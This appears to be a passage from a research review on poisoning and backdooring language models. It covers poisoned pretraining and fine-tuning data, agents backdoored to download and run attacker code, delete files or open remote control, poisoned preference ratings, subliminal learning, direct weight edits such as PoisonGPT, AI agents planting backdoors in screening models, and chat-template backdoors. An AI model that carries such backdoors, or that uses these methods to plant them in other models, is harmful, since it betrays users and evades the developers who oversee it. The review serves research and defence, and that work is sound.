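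Subtler effects faded more with further training. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data that included text praising one brand over another. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the data, the largest model favoured the attacker's brand in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After ordinary training on example answers, the figures fell to 54.0 and 51.3 per cent.

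One could still object that the proven attacks are low-stakes. A chatbot that suddenly produces nonsense is a nuisance, and its user notices at once.

### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, chose a high-stakes payload. Their models are agents that turn a user's request into a command, which the user's computer then executes. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, and so can decide what harm to do after the poisoned text is online.

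The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and used the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text. All later training stages, which used example answers, preference data on safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, contained no poison.

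The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration imitates a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. A declaration states the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change that mentions that a certain condition calls for that command. They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to slip into something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might well appear on a computer at Anthropic without the attacker's help.

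The following results for declarations after all post-training come from about 1,000 test requests for each trigger. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary string, at least 1 success in 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 success in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
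| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues got the headline figure of 92.7 per cent by giving the agent each request 32 times and counting the request as a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. They justify this by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to get into any computer at all, but the single-attempt figure of 50.9 per cent is the relevant one if the attacker needs a particular agent to misbehave on a particular occasion.

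The two measures also reveal something about how the failures fall. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)^32

With p at 1.8 per cent, this comes to about 44 per cent, but the measured figure for rare strings was 10.5 per cent. The successes must therefore have clustered in certain requests and certain training runs, while most requests never set off the backdoor. Across training runs, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent for the 4-billion model with rare strings, and from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent for the 1.7-billion model with ordinary strings.

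Declarations did far better than demonstrations, which at 4 billion weights reached only 3.2 per cent with ordinary strings and 0.0 per cent with rare ones, even over 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest, but haven't directly tested, that post-training replaces a learned style of reply while leaving a learned "fact" intact. If they are right, filtering will be harder, because a developer can search for text laid out as a chat much more easily than for a misleading sentence in a technical note.

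On a standard set of 300 command-line requests without a trigger, the finished poisoned agents never issued the malicious command. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string test requests, they issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. Models trained without poison never did. Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean models. After post-training, the poisoned agents matched the reference command exactly in 11.5 per cent of cases, compared with 11.9 per cent for the clean one.

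Part of the difference between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent may come from the tasks, because the two sets of requests differed in more than the trigger. The ordinary-string requests were for help setting up software, and some already mentioned a remote script, so a command to download and run something was a natural reply. The rare strings appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything. Hu and colleagues describe trigger-free controls for the rare-string requests only, so their results don't show how a poisoned agent would answer the same set-up requests with another company's name in the path.

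### Setting the numbers side by side

The two studies disagree less than they first appear to about how much poisoned text a backdoor needs. Souly and colleagues planted one with 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the corpus, which is 100 million tokens or roughly half a million documents, but they also tried much lower rates with rare strings on the 4-billion-parameter model. The lowest rate, 0.0005 per cent, is 500,000 tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

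| Study | Payload | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 420,000 | Works in raw models up to 13 billion weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million | Works after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command, rare string | 500,000 | 1.4% of requests, over 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command, rare string | 100 million | 10.5% of requests, over 32 attempts |

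About the same amount of poison that reliably makes a raw model produce gibberish hardly ever makes a finished agent issue a specific command. At the 0.0005 per cent rate, the agent issued the command in 0.07 per cent of single attempts. A rate 20 times higher did slightly worse over 32 attempts, succeeding on 0.8 per cent of requests. Hu and colleagues attribute this to chance, because they could afford only one training run at each rate.

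They also made five runs with exactly 250 documents, and the finished agents never issued the command. This doesn't refute the earlier result. Their documents were short, at about 200 tokens each, so the 250 totalled only about 50,000 tokens. The payload was also harder to learn and had to persist through three stages of post-training. Together, the results are best read as showing that 250 documents can teach one simple behaviour to a model that hasn't been through post-training. No experiment has yet shown whether the number of documents needed to teach a harmful action also stays constant as the corpus grows.

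If an attack needed half a million documents in the corpus, the estimate for web comments implies that an outsider would have to post about 13 million of them, even using only pages that accept comments. An attacker who owns websites, or has access to a company that sells training data, could do it with less effort.

### Larger models

None of these experiments used more than 13 billion weights or 260 billion tokens. NIST mentions a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, which is over 40 times larger, and 420,000 tokens would make up about 0.000004 per cent of it. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold.

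The evidence on model size is mixed. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack's success rose steeply with the number of weights, and they expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable. But they trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas in practice larger models are also trained on more clean text. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more prone to repeating confidential prompts, with no clear pattern for the other payloads. By contrast, when Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect after further training, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

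These experiments also left out some of what leading developers do. For example, many now add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model trains mostly on high-quality text, and nobody knows how that affects a backdoor. So size alone does not seem to make a model safe, but the claim that larger models are easier to poison rests on experiments with small ones.

### The reported DeepSeek case

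One poisoning attack may have taken place outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that went into its training data. The text reportedly let users get around the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne present the case as proof that such attacks are "already occurring in the wild", and they stress that one person did it alone.

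If the account is right, it would be the clearest public example of an outsider poisoning a major model through the web. But the summary of their report covers it in a couple of sentences, which don't identify the repositories or the trigger and cite no test. The account also fits poorly with Reese and colleagues' January 2026 finding that no hidden triggers had been seen outside the laboratory.

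Several other things could produce the same behaviour. A model connected to a search tool might read the planted text at the time of use, which would be prompt injection. Pliny is well known for publishing prompts that defeat guardrails, and a model could learn those from reposts or just be weak against them. To rule these out, an investigator would need to run R1 offline, show that the trigger works far better than similar strings, and establish that the text was online before DeepSeek collected its data. Finding the text in the training corpus would be the strongest evidence. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not that corpus, so outsiders can run the first two checks but can't search the training data.

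## Poisoning fine-tuning and preference data

An attacker who reaches the later stages of training needs far fewer poisoned examples than one who posts text on the web. Hu and colleagues put about half a million documents into a pretraining corpus to plant a malicious command, whereas Souly and colleagues planted simpler behaviour with a few dozen fine-tuning examples. The later stages are harder to reach, though, because posting online isn't enough. The attacker has to supply some of the data, rate the model's answers, or fine-tune a model and give it away.

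What each example teaches probably matters, as well as the small size of these datasets. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. A fine-tuning example pairs a request with a reply in the format users will see, whereas a web page that describes a rule may not affect what an assistant later does. Training software normally adjusts the weights only to make the assistant's words more likely, and treats the rest of the conversation as context. Each poisoned example therefore acts directly on the assistant's behaviour. There is also less training afterwards that could weaken the effect.

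### Poisoned example answers

The simplest method is to take ordinary requests, add the trigger, and write the replies the attacker wants. Training makes those replies more likely after those requests, as it does with clean examples. If the requests cover many subjects, the trigger is the main thing they have in common, so the model learns to associate it with the payload. Clean examples preserve the model's normal behaviour when the trigger is absent.

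Wan, Wallace and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model produce slanted judgements or nonsense in response to a chosen phrase, such as a politician's name, even on tasks it had never trained on. An attacker could contribute such examples to an open-source dataset that developers trust, a route described in ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, and developers who used the dataset would then train the backdoor into their own models.

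### Microsoft's work on coding agents

Poisoning can do more harm when the model operates a computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), an article on Microsoft's security blog, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. In *Kerkoporta*, a paper that shares three authors with the article, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built such agents and measured how well the attack works.

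The researchers used two open-weight Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, because people can run models of that size on their own machines. A much larger Qwen model first solved about 2,400 coding tasks while the researchers recorded each session. They then altered copies of some sessions so that the trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a file, and the agent's next step includes the payload.

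The payload is a tool call, a structured instruction to the harness, which is the program that passes text to the model and automatically carries out its commands. Syros and colleagues tried one payload that deletes the user's working files, one that reports every later command to the attacker, and one that opens the computer to remote control. With the last two, the agent also does the job the user requested, and its final reply may mention only that job.

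Each poisoned session had a clean twin, in which the agent meets the same situation without the trigger and carries on working. The twins discourage the model from treating some harmless feature of the file as the trigger. They also make the stated poison rates look higher than they are. Syros and colleagues express the rate, ρ, relative to the clean sessions alone. With one twin for each poisoned session, the share of poison in the whole training set is

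ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

so a stated rate of 50 per cent means that a quarter of the sessions were poisoned.

The researchers tested the agents on tasks held back from training and then on five popular open-source projects in which they had placed the trigger. Both models ran under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

| Stated poison rate | Poisoned sessions | Share of training set | Attack success, familiar tasks | Attack success, new projects |
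|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Up to about 240 | Up to 8% | Above zero in some runs | 0% |
| 25% | About 600 | 17% | 85.9–100% | 32.7–63.4% |
| 50% | About 1,200 | 25% | 85.9–100% | 84.1–94.8% |

Results at the lowest poisoning rates, which the researchers tried only with the payload that reports commands, complicate the idea that fine-tuning needs little poison, because a model could learn the backdoor on familiar tasks and never show it in a new project. According to Syros and colleagues, earlier studies tested backdoors almost exclusively on inputs like those in the training data, so they may understate how much poison an attacker needs. The agents rarely issued the payload without the trigger. At rates of 25 and 50 per cent, they never did so in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and rate, and in the other they did so in 5 per cent of trials.

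The attack also depended on the model's written reasoning. These models write out intermediate steps before they act, and in the poisoned sessions some of those steps noted the trigger and the payload. When the researchers removed those notes, the attack's success rate in new projects fell from 94.8 to 1.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 84.1 per cent to zero for the larger. On familiar tasks, the attack still succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time with the larger model. The notes are a drawback for the attacker because anyone who reads the agent's reasoning can see them. Syros and colleagues think further training could hide them, as other researchers have done with other backdoors, but they didn't try it.

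### Repairing the damage

Fine-tuning on the poisoned set made both models worse at programming. The smaller model's score fell from 42.9 to 38.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in Python projects, and from 31.0 to 24.1 per cent on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks. The poison itself may account for little of this decline, since Syros and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points.

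The researchers then briefly trained the models with reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 coding tasks. The models attempted each task several times, a program checked the results, and training favoured the attempts that scored above average. After 12 training steps, the smaller model scored 40.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 35.6 per cent on TerminalBench-Lite, where it did better than before the tampering. The backdoor still worked in 96.2 per cent of tests, so rewarding good programming evidently did nothing to discourage the response to the trigger.

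Syros and colleagues conclude that a tampered model can outperform the original, which gives victims a reason to choose it. The smaller tampered model did so on one test, but the original had no extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The larger model's SWE-bench score fell from 54.3 to 47.4 per cent and was 47.3 per cent after 22 steps of reinforcement learning. For this model, the paper's claim that reinforcement learning recovers "most or all" of the loss relies on scores that exclude attempts that timed out, even though a user would notice them.

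### From one harness to another

An attacker who publishes a model can't choose which harness its users will run. Syros and colleagues built their poisoned sessions in Claude Code's format, then tested the same models in two other harnesses without retraining them. Under Claude Code, the attack's success rate averaged 97.0 per cent for the smaller model and 91.0 per cent for the larger. Under Pi, an open-source harness that issues commands in a similar way, the averages were 74.0 and 77.0 per cent. They fell to 37.3 and 63.0 per cent under OpenAI's Codex, which expects commands in a different form.

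The researchers also confined the backdoor to one harness by training a version to respond only when the trigger appeared and the harness offered a particular tool found in Claude Code. This backdoor succeeded in 62.8 per cent of tests with the smaller model and 95.0 per cent with the larger. It never succeeded when the tool was missing or when the model ran under Pi. An organisation that tested the model in one harness and used it in another could easily miss such a backdoor.

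The attacker in this study controls the data, the training method and the repair stage, and then publishes the finished weights. The study is therefore strong evidence about poisoned checkpoints but much weaker evidence about poisoned datasets. Someone who only contributes to another developer's dataset can't run the repair stage. To match the best results, they would also have to poison about a quarter of the training sessions, which the developer might well notice.

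### What $100 buys

Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model controls all its fine-tuning data, and the equipment is cheap to rent. Syros and colleagues ran the poisoning stage on a single graphics processor using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, showed that she could poison an open-weight model for under $100 in about an hour, as reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). Cost and computing time evidently won't stop a determined amateur. But these figures don't show how often the payload would appear in real use, or whether it would survive a customer's own fine-tuning. They also don't cover persuading an organisation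 to install the altered copy, which may be the hardest part.

Others have reproduced this kind of attack. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, reports that a researcher planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models, using one small fine-tuning run for each. Every model the researcher checked behaved the same way. One of the five had 32 billion weights, several times as many as the models in *Kerkoporta*.

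It is less clear whether larger models are easier to poison. TechNews warns in the headline of *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), its report on Paxton-Fear's experiment, that larger models are more dangerous, and Wan and colleagues also found larger models more vulnerable. Syros and colleagues found no consistent difference between their two models, but these had 4 and 9 billion weights, which is a narrow range.

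### Poisoned preferences

Developers also ask people to compare two answers and choose the better one. From many such choices they train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. An attacker who rates answers can choose honestly unless a prompt contains the trigger, in which case they choose the answer with the payload.

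If 90 out of 100 comparisons containing the trigger favour the payload, the formula fits them best when the payload scores about 2.2 points more than the honest answer, since the natural logarithm of 90/10 is about 2.2. The reward model now ranks answers to those prompts wrongly, but the language model hasn't changed yet.

How far it changes depends on the developer. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, β, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the payload as follows:

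new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

If the starting model gives the payload once in 1,000 answers, ideal training raises that to about 0.9 per cent with a β of 1 and about 98 per cent with a β of 0.2. Real training may fall well short of this, because the model learns only from answers it produces. If few practice prompts contain the trigger and the payload is rare, the payload may never appear during training, and so never be rewarded.

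In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), an early study of preference-data poisoning, Rando and Tramèr planted a trigger word that made a model comply with harmful requests of any kind. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons was enough to mislead the reward model badly, but the backdoor reached the finished language model only when about 5 per cent were poisoned. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that would be 5,000 dishonest ratings, a lot for one contractor but feasible for a company that supplies raters.

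Members of the public may also be able to poison a model, since some systems keep learning from their users, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. An attacker could repeatedly coax the model into biased answers and give each one a "thumbs up". This requires no access to the developer's systems, though the attacker would probably need many accounts to outweigh honest users. Banerjee and Aarne describe the method as a possibility and report no experiment on how many ratings it would take.

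### Training on another model's outputs

Human answers are expensive, so developers often use one model, the teacher, to write training examples for another, the student. The *Kerkoporta* sessions came from a teacher. The student can learn the teacher's backdoor if the trigger appears in some of the tasks the teacher works on.

An attacker can also leave the teacher model unaltered and tamper with the computer it works on. If the teacher follows hostile instructions in a file there, the recording of that session becomes a poisoned training example. Prompt injection, whose effects are normally temporary, can therefore permanently change the student.

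In both cases the bad behaviour appears somewhere in the training data, where a careful reader or a filter could find it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported a more troubling case in *Subliminal Learning*, in which a model picked up a trait from data that didn't mention it. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. The student often acquired the same preference, and in one experiment it named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B, and other researchers later found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B.

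The numbers don't contain a code that any model could read. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so it seems to depend on shared starting weights. Cloud and colleagues supported this with a proof, which a simplified version can illustrate. Let both models start with weights θ, and let the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d, which gives it the trait. For some input, let J describe how the model's output changes as each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

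u = ηJᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. To see whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did, multiply the two changes:

d · u = η|Jd|²

A square is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if Jd is zero, doesn't move. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers unrelated to owls. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer Jd and the argument fails.

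The proof covers only one very small step. It establishes the direction of the change, but not that the trait will become strong enough to notice. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the teachers in the animal experiments were only given a special prompt.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) casts doubt on how general the effect is by attributing it to LoRA. If that is right, an attacker couldn't rely on it against a developer who retrains all of a model's weights. The proof could still hold in that case, even if the effect were too small to matter. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the cause of the original GPT results is harder to establish.

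## Editing the weights directly and releasing the altered model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can edit them directly, without tampering with the training data. A small, well-placed edit can replace one fact, or tie an answer to a trigger, and leave nearly all of the model's other behavior unchanged. The attacker then has to get someone to use the altered copy. Sites for sharing open-weight models make this easier, because their users already download versions that strangers have modified.

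### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. One part of each layer, the feed-forward part, works in two steps. It turns the incoming vector into a list of activations, k, and multiplies k by a matrix of weights, W, to get the vector it adds:

v = Wk

Researchers often treat k as a key and v as the value stored under it. When a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower, the key in a middle layer reflects that subject, and the value steers later layers towards "Paris". An editor who wants the model to say the tower is in Rome can change W so that the same key produces a different value.

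Meng and colleagues published a way to do this in 2022, called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The editor runs the model on several sentences about the subject to find its key, k*, then searches for a value, v*, that makes the model give the new answer. The search uses the same mathematics as training but adjusts only that one vector. A formula then gives the new weights:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

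Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, and of all the changes that achieve this, the formula picks the one that least disturbs the values under ordinary keys. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v* − Wk*) × s, where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The number s measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 for the edited subject and close to 0 for an unrelated one. A subject with an s of 0.02 gets 2 per cent of the change.

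The added matrix is rank-one, meaning that two vectors determine all its entries. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, such an edit changes a matrix of 67 million numbers, about 1 per cent of the model, but the two vectors contain only 20,480 numbers. The share of weights changed is therefore a poor measure of an edit's complexity.

Picturing the model as a store of facts is also a simplification. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where a fact seems to be stored is a poor predictor of which layer is best to edit.

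### PoisonGPT

In 2023 the security company Mithril Security used ROME to show how an altered model could reach the public. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they edited one fact in GPT-J, a model developed by the research group EleutherAI. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but still answered an unrelated question correctly.

Mithril uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's own administrators upload under the real name, so the trick relied on users misreading or mistyping it. According to the AI Incident Database, Mithril warned on the page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but didn't mention that it had rigged the model. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril made the tampering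 public.

The original and edited models differed in accuracy by only 0.1 per cent on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises hateful statements. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. They are probably right, but this test is weak evidence, because nobody would expect a change about the moon landing to affect it. It also doesn't show that the edit left the model's other historical knowledge intact. Questions about other astronauts would have tested that better. Mithril also had a commercial interest, since it was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from.

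### From a false fact to a trigger

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to everyone who asked, but an attacker can make an edit conditional by choosing a key that arises only when the text contains a trigger, and storing the payload under that key. BadEdit (Li et al., 2024) works roughly this way, using a small set of poisoned examples to calculate the change. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that BadEdit was weakest when confined to the first ten or last five of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, and almost perfect in the layers between.

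Khilar also describes TrojFM, which trains only the vectors that represent the trigger's tokens and leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged. It changed about 0.00002 per cent of Llama-3-8B and succeeded 93.5 to 98.3 per cent of the time. The security company Synacktiv has described a poisoning tool for text models with 7 to 12 billion weights, which also makes a small edit instead of retraining the model.

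These methods need someone who understands them well enough to choose the layers and prepare the examples. By late 2026, AI agents could do much of that work.

### AI agents that edit other models

In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as agents to plant backdoors in five open-weight models. The agents examined the weights, worked out what to change, and designed a trigger to match. The researchers banned training and automated search, and cut off the agents' internet access so they couldn't look up earlier attacks.

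All five targets were vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. Three screen images for harmful content, and the payload made them rate a harmful image as safe. The other two answer questions about the text in scanned documents, and the payload made them answer "1337". The trigger was always a faint pattern in the image that changed no pixel by more than four brightness levels.

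| Target | Agent | Weights changed | Cost | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Opus 5.5 | 23,757 (0.003%) | $22.52 | 93–98% |
| QwenGuard | Opus 5.5 | 712,463 (0.019%) | $15.07 | At least 98% |
| QwenGuard | Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 (0.023%) | $18.95 | At least 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Opus 5.5 | 632,831 (0.015%) | $9.80 | At least 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 (0.0003%) | $29.12 | At least 98% |
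| PaliGemma | Opus 5.5 | 404,113 (0.014%) | About $10 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | Opus 5.5 | 57,447 (0.003%) | About $21 | 78–100% |

On images without the trigger, the altered models scored within 0.02 of the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack's lowest success rate was 78 per cent, on scanned receipts, many of them tall and narrow. It always worked on receipts less than one and a half times as tall as they were wide. When the attack failed, the model still gave a garbled version of the payload instead of the true answer.

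Anthropic's safety filters stopped one further run, in which Mythos was to edit LlavaGuard, after it had taken 30 minutes and cost $8.34. They did not stop any of the other runs.

The agents mostly reused neurons that were barely active on ordinary images, which explains why normal performance hardly changed. In the two screening models that write out their verdict, some altered neurons respond to the faint pattern and others carry that signal through the network. A further set produces the payload, one neuron for each token. Each of these adds the following to the model's running vector:

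φ(a) × b × d

φ(a) is close to zero unless the trigger is present, and b is close to 1 only at that neuron's assigned position in the reply, so the product is large only when both conditions hold. The vector d strongly favours the right token. This is the key-and-value idea again, with a and b testing the key and d as the value.

The two agents attacked different parts of ShieldGemma. Opus edited the last layer to favour a "safe" verdict. Mythos edited the part that processes images so that it encoded any picture with the trigger as if it were a blank grey square, which the untouched layers rated as safe.

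The price of under $30 covers only the agents' tokens, not the graphics processor that ran the target models or the expertise of the researchers, who wrote the agents' tools and built a server that scored each attempt. The study is still good evidence that an attacker no longer needs to know which weights to change. There is less evidence for text-only models. Dabholkar and colleagues cite one experiment in which Google's Gemini edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model, so that it gave a chosen reply to a question about the weather, and another that covered small networks and a text classifier.

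### A backdoor in the memory component

Some new language models have a separate memory, a huge table of learned vectors, which gives an attacker another part of the model to alter. Short runs of tokens in the text determine which rows the model looks up, and a gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the result affects the model's running vector. The table can be kept in cheap storage because the model needs only a few rows at a time.

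Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, put a backdoor in this component by training only the memory's own weights, whereas ROME and the agents' edits did not use training. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight language model with 176 billion weights, they changed 32.8 million (0.019 per cent), all in the part that processes retrieved rows. They left the table itself unchanged.

The payload was compliance with harmful requests. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on requests from each of two standard sets, then tested each copy on unseen requests from the same set.

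| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

A second trigger reached 67.0 per cent on HarmBench, so the first result was not due to a lucky choice of trigger. The edit may have slightly reduced accuracy. On 100 harmless factual questions, the altered model got 84 right and the original got 87, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

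To check that the memory carried the backdoor, Fogel and colleagues built a tiny model with 14.2 million weights. Its backdoor worked 96.6 per cent of the time, but only 0.32 per cent of the time when they closed the gates while the model read the trigger.

Pillar Security (2026), which did the work with Fujitsu, announced the attack on 13 October and named DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as another model with this kind of memory. The paper reports no test of that model. Its DeepSeek experiment used an older 7-billion-weight chatbot with an added memory. The backdoor was much less well hidden there, because the altered model complied with 23.9 per cent of harmful requests even without the trigger, compared with 79.5 per cent with it.

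### What happens to an altered copy

Once someone releases an altered model, other people usually adapt it, combine it with other models or compress it, then upload the result under a new name. The security company ProjectDiscovery warned that any edited open model can carry a backdoor, a warning Bruce Schneier reposted in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026). The most popular kind of edited model is the "abliterated" model, from which somebody has subtracted the direction in the weights that makes it refuse requests. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with that word in their names in November 2026. Individuals uploaded most of them, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. Abliteration changes the weights by design, so a mismatch with the original doesn't look suspicious.

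People often share the extra weights that LoRA trains as a separate file, called an adapter. The adapter contains the whole change, so its origin is clear. If someone adds that change, d, to the original weights, W, and publishes W + d as a single model, anyone who has W can still subtract it to recover d.

The origin is lost when somebody merges models. If another model has weights W + c, where c is a harmless change, averaging the two gives

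W + ½d + ½c

Subtracting W now leaves ½(d + c), and arithmetic alone cannot separate the attacker's part from the rest. An investigator would need the models that went into the merge, or an accurate record of them. Merging also halves the planted change, which may stop the trigger from working.

Compression makes tracing even harder. It rounds each weight to 8 or 4 bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware, and the resulting file no longer matches any fingerprint the original developer published. A user could compress the original in the same way and compare the results, but only if they knew which original and which settings to use, and renaming the file can hide which model it came from. Pillar Security therefore advises organisations to check a model's integrity and origin, particularly when somebody has converted, compressed or repackaged it.

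Rounding the weights to fewer bits can also disable a backdoor, but not reliably. Dabholkar and colleagues compressed six of their altered models this way and tested each on 50 samples. Opus's backdoor in ShieldGemma still worked every time at both 8 and 4 bits, and the one in PaliGemma worked 96 per cent of the time at 4 bits. Compression broke other models, including QwenGuard, which gave malformed replies to almost every input at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Opus's backdoor in QwenGuard never worked, yet the model agreed with an untampered copy on 98 per cent of clean inputs. This result contradicts the researchers' conclusion that compression either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model.

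Repackaging a model can add a backdoor without changing its weights. GGUF, a common format for models that people run on their own computers, bundles the weights with a chat template, a short program that formats the conversation before the model processes it. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the template so that it adds hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appears, a change that comparing only the weights would not reveal.

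### What the undetectability theorems prove

Direct edits tend to leave traces. When Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent only the weights, it flagged every model they had altered. But cryptographers have proved that an attacker can leave no trace in certain kinds of network.

The idea goes back to Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Imagine an auditor who receives a model from a trainer who may or may not be honest. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test the auditor could run, the difference

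|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)|

is negligibly small. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. The definition therefore leaves open whether a backdoor would be detectable with unlimited computing power.

Their broader result hides a backdoor from an auditor who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether fine details of the input form a valid signature and, if they do, gives the attacker's answer. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature, so the backdoor is as hard to find as the signature scheme is to break. The construction works for any classifier, but someone who can read the weights could find the part that checks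 signatures.

The other result holds even when the auditor sees the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to classifiers with one hidden layer, where the trainer draws the first set of weights at random and never adjusts them. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random draws, giving them a hidden pattern. The attacker can then flip a classification by changing the input slightly in a way that exploits the pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution, such as one related to the problem behind new quantum-resistant encryption standards.

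*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a weakness in one version of this second construction. An outsider without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the attacker's do, so the backdoor is hidden but gives its owner no real advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem applies to deep networks and remains true against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix, A, that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m. The attacker picks a secret list of whole numbers, z, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

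A(x + z) ≈ Ax

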